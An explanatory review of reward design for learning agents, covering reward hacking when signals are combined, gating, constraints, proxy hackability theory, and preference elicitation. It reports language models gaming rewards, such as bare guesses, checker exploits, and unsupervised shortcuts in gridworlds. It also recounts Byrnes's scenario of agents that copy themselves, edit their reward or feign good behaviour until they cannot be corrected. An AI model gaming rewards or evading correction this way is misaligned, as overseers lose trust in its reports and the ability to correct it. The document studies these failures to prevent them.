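| Correct and long | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 1 |

In the group of four above, the wrong guess now has an advantage of about −0.58, and the correct solution has +1.73. For each additional auxiliary signal, the formula adds λₖAₖ to the numerator and λₖ to the denominator. The tokamak reward on DIII-D made pressure conditional on predicted risk in much the same way.

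A second theorem shows that, in the same model, gating leads the agent to careful attempts from any starting point and for any positive λ, provided such attempts sometimes succeed (ρ > 0) and η is below 1. However, the model assumes that a careful attempt earns both signals exactly as often as the shortcut does, so choosing it never lowers the chance of being both correct and brief.

Without that assumption, gating is weaker than a strict priority order because it can still trade correctness for brevity. Suppose short working gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and long working 60 per cent. At λ = 1, short working earns an average reward of 0.4 and long working 0.3, so the agent learns to be brief and loses accuracy. At λ = 0.25, long working earns the higher reward, averaging 0.48.

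Usually the designer knows which signal should be the anchor. If she doesn't, Li and colleagues suggest training a copy of the model on each signal alone for 300 steps and choosing the signal that changes the model least. They measure the change by how improbable the copy's outputs are under the original model, averaged per token. A copy that has learned an odd trick, such as replying to everything with a bare guess, produces text that the original would almost never write.

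In Li and colleagues' main experiments, this method always picked correctness, and the copies trained on auxiliary signals changed 2.8 to 23 times as much as the copy trained on correctness. But as they acknowledge, a small change doesn't prove that a signal is trustworthy. For example, a model that already flatters its users would hardly need to change to earn a reward for flattery.

### Testing sums, weights and gates

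The main experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On maths, Li and colleagues combined correctness with one of two auxiliary signals. One rewarded responses shorter than 200 tokens. The other was deliberately flawed and rewarded any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5 per cent of the problems. The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

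| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
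| Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When the reward was a sum that included the brevity signal, responses shrank to about nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. Before training, the smaller model gave correct answers 6.8 per cent of the time and brief ones only 2.4 per cent of the time. Brevity took over because the model could earn the reward for it every time once it had learned how.

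Calibrating the weights can be unreliable. With the flawed signal, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked almost as well as correctness alone on the larger model, but training collapsed on the smaller one. The smaller model solves fewer problems, so more of its groups probably contain no correct answer, which is when GRPO cancels the weights. Li and colleagues tried five auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on that model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative.

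MO-GRPO's collapse is consistent with the translation results, where the main problem was that one signal varied more than the other. Putting signals on the same scale addresses that difference, but it can't make correct answers easier to produce. Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO or the adaptive weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about those methods.

Rewarding only responses that earn both signals also failed. This rule takes the lower of the two signals, much like the reward that led the fitness agent to choose Balance. With the brevity signal, a correct but long solution earns nothing, while a bare guess is occasionally right, so both models learned to guess. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help either, because a weak penalty let the takeover happen and a strong one stopped nearly all learning.

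Gating kept most of the accuracy. On the larger model with the brevity signal, accuracy reached 0.581, and the average response was 44 per cent shorter than with correctness alone. But more of the wrong answers became short too. Subtracting the reported rates shows that about 37 per cent of responses were short and wrong, compared with 8 per cent after training on correctness alone. Although a wrong answer earns nothing for being short, the model seems to have learned to write shorter responses in general.

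λ was also a poor control. On the smaller model, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the share of short responses from 53 to 43 per cent. Raising it further to 2 increased the share to 62 per cent, and at 4 it was 61 per cent. Accuracy stayed between 25 and 28 per cent throughout, so the choice of λ was fairly safe, but a designer couldn't use it to select a particular response length.

Programming tests grounded rewards more directly, because running time is a physical measurement. Li and colleagues gave one reward to programs that passed all their tests and another to programs that finished in under 60 milliseconds. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, the larger model wrote fast programs that gave wrong answers, and its pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 when trained on correctness alone. With gating, pass@4 was 0.595 and the average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds.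 When they changed the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, training on the sum led to programs that stopped almost immediately, and pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 with gating.

When the reward was the sum of terms for correctness, brevity and negative answers, the larger model exploited brevity first and then negative answers. Its accuracy on single attempts fell to 1.8 per cent. Accuracy was 45.2 per cent with gating and 50.3 per cent when only correctness was rewarded.

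Both *Multi-Reward Hacking* and Yuan and colleagues' paper are preprints from the last few weeks. Li and colleagues also built the auxiliary signals themselves, with sharp thresholds that a shortcut could meet every time. A reward that rose gradually as responses got shorter might behave differently. Gating also requires an anchor that the designer can trust. A program that passes its tests by cheating earns full credit for correctness, and it earns the speed reward too if it runs fast.

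### Which signal the Lagrangian baseline limited

Li and colleagues' appendix shows that the Lagrange multiplier applied a limit to the auxiliary signal, brevity. The agent maximised correctness, which had no minimum, and the multiplier increased the reward for brevity whenever fewer than half of the responses were short. Li and colleagues list constrained methods among those that fail, but the multiplier's poor results don't show that a minimum for correctness would fail. For the fitness user, the equivalent would be trying to protect her recovery by setting a minimum for activity.

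The limit also stopped affecting the reward early on. The multiplier started at 0.5. Once every response was short, it fell by 0.025 per update and reached zero after 20 updates. From then on, the model trained on correctness alone, the same reward that produced a pass@4 of 0.634 in the run without brevity. Its pass@4 still ended at 0.222, with every response short. This is good evidence of lock-in, because removing the auxiliary reward did not undo the takeover by the end of the 500-step run.

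With the flawed signal, the limit itself was harmful. It required at least half of the answers to be negative, but only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer, so any model that met the limit had to get at least 45 per cent of the problems wrong.

The baseline didn't always collapse. On two Llama models with the brevity signal, it kept accuracy above 0.6. Gating reached 0.657 and 0.627 on the same models, and correctness alone reached 0.766 on both.

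A designer who cares most about correctness would set a minimum for it and then maximise brevity. Li and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't count against constraints in general or show that gating is better than a limit on the right signal. Such a limit might still be ineffective under GRPO in any group without a correct answer, because a Lagrange multiplier is also a weight and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. Dr. GRPO would avoid that, but somebody would need to test the combination.

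### What to plot during training

A designer can catch many takeovers by plotting each signal separately, along with a held-out measure that is not part of the reward. In Yuan and colleagues' maths run, the summed reward looked like steady success, but a plot of accuracy would have revealed the collapse within five steps.

A gain in accuracy can mislead if the model started out poorly. In Li and colleagues' test with the brevity signal, training on the sum raised the larger model's pass@4 from 0.076 to 0.220, but the same training budget achieved 0.634 with correctness alone. The untrained model probably scored so low because it often hit the 512-token limit before finishing. A short run on the primary signal alone gives the designer a fair reference, and the extra training is a small burden compared with deploying a model that has learned to guess.

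Response length can reveal problems that are hard to see from accuracy. A small Llama model trained on very hard problems with the sum of the rewards scored 0.172, not far below the 0.201 from training on correctness alone, but its typical response was only eight tokens long. Plotting how often each combination of signals occurs also helps, because separate averages can't show whether the short answers are the correct ones.

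The plots have to cover training through to the end. In one run with a 30-billion-parameter model and the negative-answer signal, the summed reward performed about as well as correctness alone for most of the run, but then accuracy fell to 0.044.

The held-out measure should assess success in a different way from the reward, as GPT-4o-mini's comparisons did in the translation tests. Scoring new problems with the same checker would show whether the model had memorised the training set, but not whether it had learned to exploit a flaw in the checker, because the same trick would work on the new problems. If the curves separate, the designer should return to a copy of the model saved before that point, since setting the auxiliary weight to zero may come too late.

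## What separate signals and limits leave open to exploitation

A flawed measurement can defeat a safeguard as easily as it defeats a plain reward. Weighted sums, reward vectors and limits all rely on instrument readings, so none of them corrects a false one.

### A plan that fools the step counter

Suppose the fitness agent discovers a fourth plan, Spoof, in which the user rides the bumpy bus for several hours a day while her step counter counts the jolts as steps. She hardly exercises, but her recorded activity is 14 and her recovery is 6.

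| Weekly plan | Recorded activity | Recovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Balance | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rest | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Spoof | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Spoof has by far the highest equal-weight sum. It also has the most recorded activity among the plans that meet the recovery limit of at least 4. Rewarding the lower of the two scores still favors Spoof, which earns 6 while Balance earns 5.

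Separate signals can even make things worse for someone choosing a plan. Spoof beats Push and Balance on both scores, so the Pareto front shrinks to Spoof and Rest. A user who chose from the front would never see a plan that includes real training.

Target ranges of 4 to 6 would penalise Spoof for its excess activity, but the agent could shorten the bus ride until the counter shows 5 and then earn as much as it would with Balance.

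The designer needs a measurement that a bus ride can't raise, such as a timed run. Suppose Push scores 6 on this fitness test, Balance 5, Rest 2 and Spoof 0.

| Weekly plan | Sum of all three signals | Recovery at least 4 | Test at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 17 | No | Yes |
| Balance | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Rest | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Spoof | 20 | Yes | No |

Spoof still has the highest sum, because its false activity score outweighs its zero on the test. With a weight above 1.5 on the test, Spoof would no longer have the highest sum, but the agent would then pick Push. With the two limits applied every week, only Balance and Rest remain, and the agent picks Balance because it has more activity.

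If the same limits apply to averages, the agent can use Spoof in two weeks out of three and Push in the third. The test then averages exactly 2, recovery averages 4.3 and recorded activity averages 12.7. Every limit holds, although the user rides the bus in most weeks. Results on a real fitness test would also change over months, not within a week, so Spoof might go undetected for some time even under the weekly limit.

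### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of when this kind of failure is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is the expected return on the proxy and J₂ is the expected return on the true reward. In other words, a change that raises the proxy return lowers the true return. If the two-signal sum is the proxy and the fitness test stands in for the true reward, moving from Balance to Spoof raises the proxy from 10 to 20 and lowers the true reward from 5 to 0.

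A proxy reward can leave out something the owner values and still be safe, meaning that it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Small differences in value can also affect whether a proxy is safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

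These examples assume the robot doesn't randomise. Once an agent may use any policy, including random ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A small example shows why:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
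| A or C, on a coin toss | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, but it scores B above a coin toss between A and C, even though the coin toss has the higher true reward. Whenever a proxy is wrong about how far apart policies are, it ranks some mixture of them incorrectly.

The theorem still holds among policies that come close to the best possible return, so avoiding bad policies in training does not solve the problem. It also holds among nearly deterministic policies. By the same reasoning, it holds under a limit on averages if some policy meets the limit with room to spare, because slightly different policies then meet it too. A limit has to narrow the choice of policies much further before the theorem stops applying. The weekly limits in the fitness example did so by leaving only Balance and Rest, which are in the same order whether ranked by recorded activity or by the test.

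With a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one. But the proof constructs it from the true reward, so a designer who needs a proxy because the true reward is unknown can't use this method.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues doing so. A hackable reward may therefore never cause hacking in practice. They mention constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward but don't analyse it.

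### Attributes missing from the reward

The theorem doesn't predict how much harm a proxy will do. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the harm from one common fault, a reward that leaves out things people care about. In their model, a person wants more of each of the world's L attributes, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so the agent can't increase them all indefinitely.

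One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designer rewards only revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure, the agent raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero, the lowest value allowed. The total then drops to 14.1.

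The general result is worse. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, pursuing any fixed, incomplete reward eventually brings utility below any level one cares to name. This requires three main assumptions:

- The proxy always rises when one of its attributes rises, and the agent pushes it as high as it can go.
- Any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each attribute has diminishing returns or growing costs.
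- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum for its loss to be disastrous.

All the measurements in this model are accurate, so better sensors wouldn't help. A longer reward vector or an extra limit helps only with attributes that somebody has thought to include. A target range falls outside the theorem because its reward stops rising, which counts in its favour but doesn't prove that it is safe.

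Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to make the agent hold constant every attribute the reward omits. Every increase in reward then also increases the person's utility, as long as the reward matches that utility for the attributes it includes. But the agent has to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, which they admit is hard.

The other remedy is to let the person change the reward at regular intervals. She should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility each would bring per unit of the shared resource:

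sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

U is her utility, C is the resource used, and sᵢ is the level of attribute i. In the example, the sensitivity for attribute i is 1/(2sᵢ). If revenue and engagement have reached 7 and diversity and well-being have fallen to 1, the sensitivities are about 0.07 for the first two and 0.5 for the last two, so she should now reward diversity and well-being.

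This guarantees improvement only if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world much between her decisions. Without the rule against waste, the agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and switching it off at once would give the best guarantee. If the two remedies are combined, so that she rewards the most and least sensitive attributes in each round and the agent holds the rest constant, the world converges on the best possible state.

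The second remedy resembles Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward and gives their scheme some theoretical support. But the person in the model sees the true state of every attribute, including those the reward omits. A user who relies on her watch wouldn't know that Spoof had replaced her training, so she wouldn't know to correct the reward. The remedy also requires that she remain free to change the reward, which an agent might have reason to prevent.

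### Measures that share an error

An extra measurement protects the user only if it fails in different circumstances from the others. Suppose the agent can choose among 1,000 plans, and each of two sensors gives a false high reading for 100 of them. If the errors are independent, about ten plans get false high readings from both sensors, but if the errors have the same cause, the same 100 plans do. Even ten are a problem when the agent searches for the highest score, because it has to find only one of them to exploit both sensors.

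Averaging more sensors has the same weakness. If each has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n sensors has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten sensors still has 55 per cent of the variance of one, and adding more sensors never brings it below 50 per cent. The designer may also not notice that two measures share a source. If the watch estimated fitness from step counts instead of a timed run, Spoof would probably do well on the fitness test too.

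Learned rewards also have this problem. A common precaution is to train several models to predict human ratings and combine their scores. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in the title of a 2023 paper that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on similar ratings may learn the same mistake, such as preferring longer answers, and their agreement then gives false reassurance.

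A limit may also depend on a learned model. For example, a designer might cap the injury risk that a model estimates from the user's past training. The agent can then stay under the cap by lowering her actual risk or by finding a plan whose risk the model underestimates. A Lagrange multiplier rewards both equally, and as it rises, the agent gains more from exploiting the model's errors.

Such errors are most likely on plans unlike any in the training data, which are also the plans a searching agent tends to find. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many existing reward models struggle to generalise reliably beyond their training data, and that models that score each step of an argument can suffer severe hacking because their signals are noisier. It also warns that a model's accuracy on labelled examples may not match its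 usefulness in reinforcement learning. The survey covers rewards for reasoning, not cost models for physical harm, so it is only indirect evidence here.

Even an unbiased model can fail when the agent works right at a limit. Suppose the limit requires a recovery of at least 4, and the model's estimate is equally likely to be half a point too high or half a point too low. Ten plans have a true recovery of 3.5 and more activity than any plan that really reaches 4. Each passes only if the model overestimates its recovery. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9 per cent, and the agent will pick one that passes. The user almost certainly gets less recovery than the limit requires, even though the model's average error is zero. A safety margin therefore has to cover the largest likely error, because the agent selects for errors in its favour.

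### Language models in simple worlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. In the environments meant to test for misspecified rewards, the software records both the reward the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designer wanted.

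In Tomato Watering, the agent should water plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of only 3.41. Tomato Watering is the closest match to Spoof because the agent can corrupt the observation. A limit on the number of dry plants would fail too if the software counted them from the corrupted observation.

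The models in these results were tested without further training, and the prompts left out the purpose of each task, so a low hidden score may reflect confusion rather than exploitation. In Boat Race, where an agent should complete laps of a track, one Qwen model's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when the prompt included the goal. High hidden scores can also be misleading. Another Qwen model did well on a test of whether agents accept being switched off, but only because it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect.

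Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are stronger evidence. They used GRPO to train four Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow that gave a reward. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero, although completing laps would have earned about 50. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap.

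In another environment, a short route crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Training at that size stopped before it fully converged, so the final gap might differ.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several obvious remedies, which failed. They gave credit for individual steps, encouraged the models to explore, let them see more of their past moves and rewarded more varied outputs. The models found the nearest reward so quickly that they never tried the intended behaviour, similar to the lock-in on short answers in mathematics.

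The study didn't test reward vectors or limits, but its environments suggest where each might help. In Boat Race, requiring a minimum number of laps would rule out stepping back and forth, provided the agent ever completed a lap during training. In the supervisor task, a limit on entering the penalised square would work only if the software counted every entry, including unsupervised ones.

### Limiting detected hacking

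Another approach is to detect hacking and put the limit on that. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, apply it to language models that have already been trained on learned human preferences. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the model before and after that training.
2. Train a new reward model to tell the two sets of answers apart. Its scores approximate what the training had rewarded.
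3. Split each score into contributions from many features, such as padding an answer or refusing a request.
4. Use known examples of hacking to find features that contribute unusually strongly to their scores.
5. Retrain the language model with those features removed from the reward, penalised or limited.

The version with a limit maximises the remaining reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average contribution of the suspect features below a ceiling, typically 10 to 20 per cent of the original contribution. Beigi and colleagues measured how far the proxy reward exceeded the known true reward in a synthetic test. Two other tests covered refusals of harmless requests and answers that were both longer and worse than the alternatives.

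| Method | True reward | Excess of proxy | Harmless requests refused | Longer and worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 42% |
| Suspect features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 21% |
| Fixed penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 16% |
| Limit | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 15% |

The limit worked well and spared the designers from tuning a penalty, but the fixed penalty worked about as well, so most of the benefit came from identifying the right features.

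The method needs around 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so somebody must already know what the hacking looks like. It also works only after a model has learned the behaviour. The ceiling applies to what the detector finds, which makes the detector another learned cost model. Given one hacked answer and one normal answer, the detector would score the hacked one higher about 86 to 91 per cent of the time, so further training against it could favour the hacks it misses.

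### Constraints that a model writes for itself

People can't list every harm in advance, so *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write three to five constraints for the task before it acts, such as not deleting protected files. The model then proposes several actions or answers, and the software has it combine the best and rewrite the worst. GPT-4o ranks the results, and the agent stops if all of them break the constraints. The method doesn't require retraining the model.

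Wan and colleagues tested this on two kinds of task. In one, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets became more toxic over time in 76.00 per cent of GPT-4's runs without the method and 36.73 per cent with it. In the other, simulated tasks that used software tools, the method reduced GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.22 to 6.99 per cent, while its helpfulness score fell only from 7.57 to 7.28.

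With GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5, the method reduced the growth in toxicity less than a simple prompt that put safety ahead of the task. The unsafe-behaviour figures are uncertain, because the paper gives GPT-4 a rate of 0.69 per cent in a later comparison that appears to describe the same method. With three candidates per step, each task took about 24 model calls, compared with fewer than five for the ordinary agent.

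Writing constraints alone cut GPT-4's rate of growing toxicity to 41.66 per cent, so it accounts for most of that improvement. This is encouraging because the model can think of harms that the user didn't mention. But it can't write a constraint against a harm it doesn't foresee, and someone or something must still judge whether an action breaks a written constraint. In the tool tasks, GPT-4o helped choose the actions and GPT-4 judged whether they were unsafe. Two models from the same developer may miss the same harms. The agents also ran on fairly old models, and more capable ones might find subtler ways round their own constraints.

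### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that whichever signals Silver and Sutton's plan uses, it would produce powerful agents that are indifferent to whether people live or die. He starts with their fitness example. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps together could force her to exercise, drug her to make her sleep and stop her from switching it off.

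He argues that adding her feedback to the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could force or manipulate her into giving good feedback. Adjusting the mix of signals over time doesn't help either. If a reward can combine 100 signals in any proportion, and every combination would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible, then choosing cleverly among them still ends in disaster. He calls this set of rewards a "snake pit".

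Byrnes also expects problems with what the agent learns to value. Many agents plan with a learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong about new kinds of plan. Usually, the actual reward corrects the estimate afterwards. But if the plan was for the agent to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward, the correction comes too late.

Developers now correct bad behaviour by training an agent, watching what it does and changing the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can stop them.

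One reader replied that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to make agents extremely capable, in which case the solution would also help with alignment. Byrnes answered that ordinary debugging will probably fix the dishonesty of current reasoning models, but that he, Silver and Sutton are discussing future systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning.

The weakest step in his argument is the claim that every combination of signals is dangerous. He supports it with hypothetical cases, and whether it is true depends on what the agent can do. The agent that ran the chiller plants, for example, had no way to threaten anybody, whatever its reward. The claim is more plausible for an agent with money, computer access and years to plan, and such an agent is closer to what Silver and Sutton describe.

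A reward vector does little to answer this objection. It would show that forced exercise had ruined the user's recovery, but it would not reveal a problem with the paint shaker if no other signal tracked real exercise. Choosing a different point on the Pareto front still means choosing among policies that score highly on the same signals.

A limit can rule out a known abuse, but Byrnes expects the agent to look for the nearest strategy the limit doesn't cover. If a paperclip-making agent must not cause signs of human distress, it can prevent the signs instead of the distress. Restricting what the agent can do is more reliable than limiting a signal, since an agent that can't touch the tracker can't put it on a paint shaker. Byrnes warns that relying on this against increasingly capable agents turns safety into a contest with them. He sees some merit in rewarding only short-term results because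 the agent would have less reason to seize control, but this would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Human choice works best against false measurements, because someone who knows that a plan consists of bus rides can reject it however well it scores. This works only if she can see what the plan involves and reject it before it does lasting harm, and if the agent hasn't influenced her judgement.

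## Leaving trade-offs to people and changing them later

A designer who wants people to settle the trade-offs can ask them before training, once several policies exist, or while the agent is still learning. The timing affects how much people know when they choose and how easily they can change their minds. Hayes and colleagues describe six scenarios for multi-objective learning, which differ mainly in when the user's preferences become known and whether they may change later.

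### Stating preferences before training

Some users can write down what they want in advance. A traveller may have a fixed budget, an arrival time and a preferred means of transport, so the agent has to learn only one policy. But she has to set weights, limits or some other rule for a list of signals before she has seen any results. If she dislikes the outcome, the designer usually has to train the agent again.

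This procedure needs the least computing and leaves a written rule that other people can check. But whoever writes the rule has to guess what it will produce. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the weight on a power plant's output won't necessarily double the output. They also compare two studies of a wet clutch, which runs in oil and should engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining them and found some better policies, so engineers who stop at the first acceptable policy may miss better ones without knowing it.

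With Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward, the user avoids this guesswork because she only has to rate what has already happened. Her ratings can also reflect a sore knee that no sensor records. However, a rating doesn't identify what to change, whereas a minimum recovery of 4 specifies both the signal and the level she wants.

### Choosing from trained policies

In Hayes and colleagues' decision support scenario, the agent first learns a set of policies and people then choose among them. Wind farms suit this approach, since running turbines for more power also wears them out faster. Engineers can't yet predict well how a control action will affect maintenance costs, so any weight they set in advance is a guess. Hayes and colleagues would rather give operators a range of control strategies, from those that spare the turbines to those that maximise power.

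The fitness user would see the three plans, each with both scores. She could choose Balance without explaining why, and if she preferred Push next month, she could switch without retraining. Because the software saves each policy, she could also go back to exactly the one she had before. If the network learned from her satisfaction ratings instead, she might have to try both Push and Rest before it learned that she disliked them, and later fine-tuning could change a plan she was happy with.

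A list covers only the signals that somebody chose to measure. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025), a study of mixed-reality interface layouts, acknowledges that its method can estimate preferences only about objectives the designers have defined. The sore knee would be missing from the fitness user's list too. Ratings have an advantage here, though a comment box that somebody reads would probably be more useful than either ratings or a list.

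### Answering questions while the agent learns

A traveller may know what she will pay for a journey but find it hard to put a number on comfort. In the interactive scenario, the agent learns about her preferences and the environment at the same time. It shows her a few possible journeys, she ranks them, and it uses her ranking to refine its estimate of what she wants. *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2016) gives an example of a card she might see, with back-to-back bars that compare two options on each measure. She picks the better option or marks them as equal.

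Suppose the fitness user says she prefers Balance to both Push and Rest. No weight ranks Balance above the other two, so these two answers are enough to show that a weighted sum doesn't fit her preferences.

She can answer differently later, but she can't directly cancel what the agent has inferred. Her early answers may also affect which policies exist. If they lead the agent to stop training hard plans, Push may not be available when she decides to enter a race.

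This procedure is the closest to Silver and Sutton's, since both have a model that learns from the user's feedback. But in a comparison she judges two sets of visible results, while a rating covers everything about her week. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) also argues that people find absolute scores harder to give than comparisons, and that the scores shift with mood and even with the weather.

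### Weights, limits and lists as controls

The fitness plans show how differently these choices behave when the user adjusts them.

| Control | Adjustment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on activity | 0.49 to 0.51 | Rest | Push |
| Limit on average recovery | 4 to 5 | Average activity of 7 | Average activity of 6 |
| Limit on each week's recovery | 4 to 5 | Balance | Balance |
| Limit on each week's recovery | 5 to 5.1 | Balance | Rest |
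| Choice from the list | Push to Balance | Push | Balance |

The weight is the worst control here. A change of 0.02 takes the user from the gentlest plan to the hardest.

The limit on average recovery has the smoothest effect. For any limit between 1 and 10, average activity is 11 minus the limit, so she can predict it exactly. But the agent meets the limit by mixing Push and Rest weeks. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 reduces Push from six weeks in nine to five, and the remaining Push weeks are as hard as before, so the average would mislead her if she wanted gentler weeks.

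A weekly limit protects her every week but responds in jumps. It works well for a requirement she knows in advance, such as a doctor's instruction.

Choosing from the list gives her the most direct control because she can see each plan before she takes it. She can't get slightly more activity than Balance, since no such plan exists, but she can see that from the list. For a handful of policies, a list is probably the best choice. With hundreds, she would need a limit or a series of questions to narrow them down.

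Better displays can improve the other controls. The survey *Recent Research Advances on Interactive Machine Learning* (2018) describes WeightLifter, a tool that lets people explore where a ranking is sensitive to small changes in the weights. A fitness app could mark 0.5 on the slider and show the plan on each side. The user would then expect the jump, though she still couldn't reach Balance.

A reward network tuned by ratings has no comparable adjustment. If the user lowers her rating from 6 to 4, the effect depends on the network's training and on all her earlier ratings, so neither she nor the designer can calculate it beforehand.

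### Experiments on asking people

Zintgraf and colleagues studied how software can help people choose from a large set of trained policies. After each answer, their software updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how much the user would like each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It then shows her a new option with a good chance of beating the best so far. They compared three kinds of question:

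- In pairwise comparison, the user chooses between the current winner and the new option.
- In ranking, she inserts the new option into an ordered list of everything she has seen.
- In clustering, she picks the best option and sorts the rest into good and bad.

With simulated users, ranking generally found the best options and pairwise comparison did worst. The model did better if it began by assuming that preferences were linear with equal weights, but the results suffered if it kept this assumption for more than a few questions.

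They then recruited 50 people online to choose among job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. Each participant followed the preferences of an assigned persona and spent one minute on each kind of question. They answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 of the other kinds. All three methods led to similarly good jobs, so the advantage ranking had in the simulations didn't appear with real people, at least when they had only a minute.

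Participants most often felt that the software understood them when they answered pairwise questions, but they most often chose ranking as a decision tool and least often chose clustering. Feeling understood was therefore a poor guide to both the quality of the result and the tool people wanted, which is a reason for caution about any system that learns from satisfaction alone.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam tested the method with their own preferences. The software offered them traffic control settings for one of the city's busiest areas, each measured on 11 signals such as delays and queue lengths for different road users. Removing dominated settings had reduced 256 options to 75. The experts were satisfied after 20 and 22 pairwise questions but after only 8 and 12 ranking questions, and both preferred ranking.

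The two experts chose the same setting when they ranked the options but different settings when they answered pairwise questions. At least one of them therefore made a different decision depending on the method used, even though the options were the same. Two people are too few to show which method is more reliable, but designers shouldn't assume that answers simply reveal preferences people already had.

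Later work also suggests that the interface used to collect preferences matters. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared agents' behaviour in pairs and in groups they could explore. Policies trained on the group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on pairs. All but one of the experts gave more preferences through the group interface, so part of the gain may come from more data. The policies were scored against a known reward, which makes the comparison clear but doesn't show how well the interface would capture a goal that nobody had written down.

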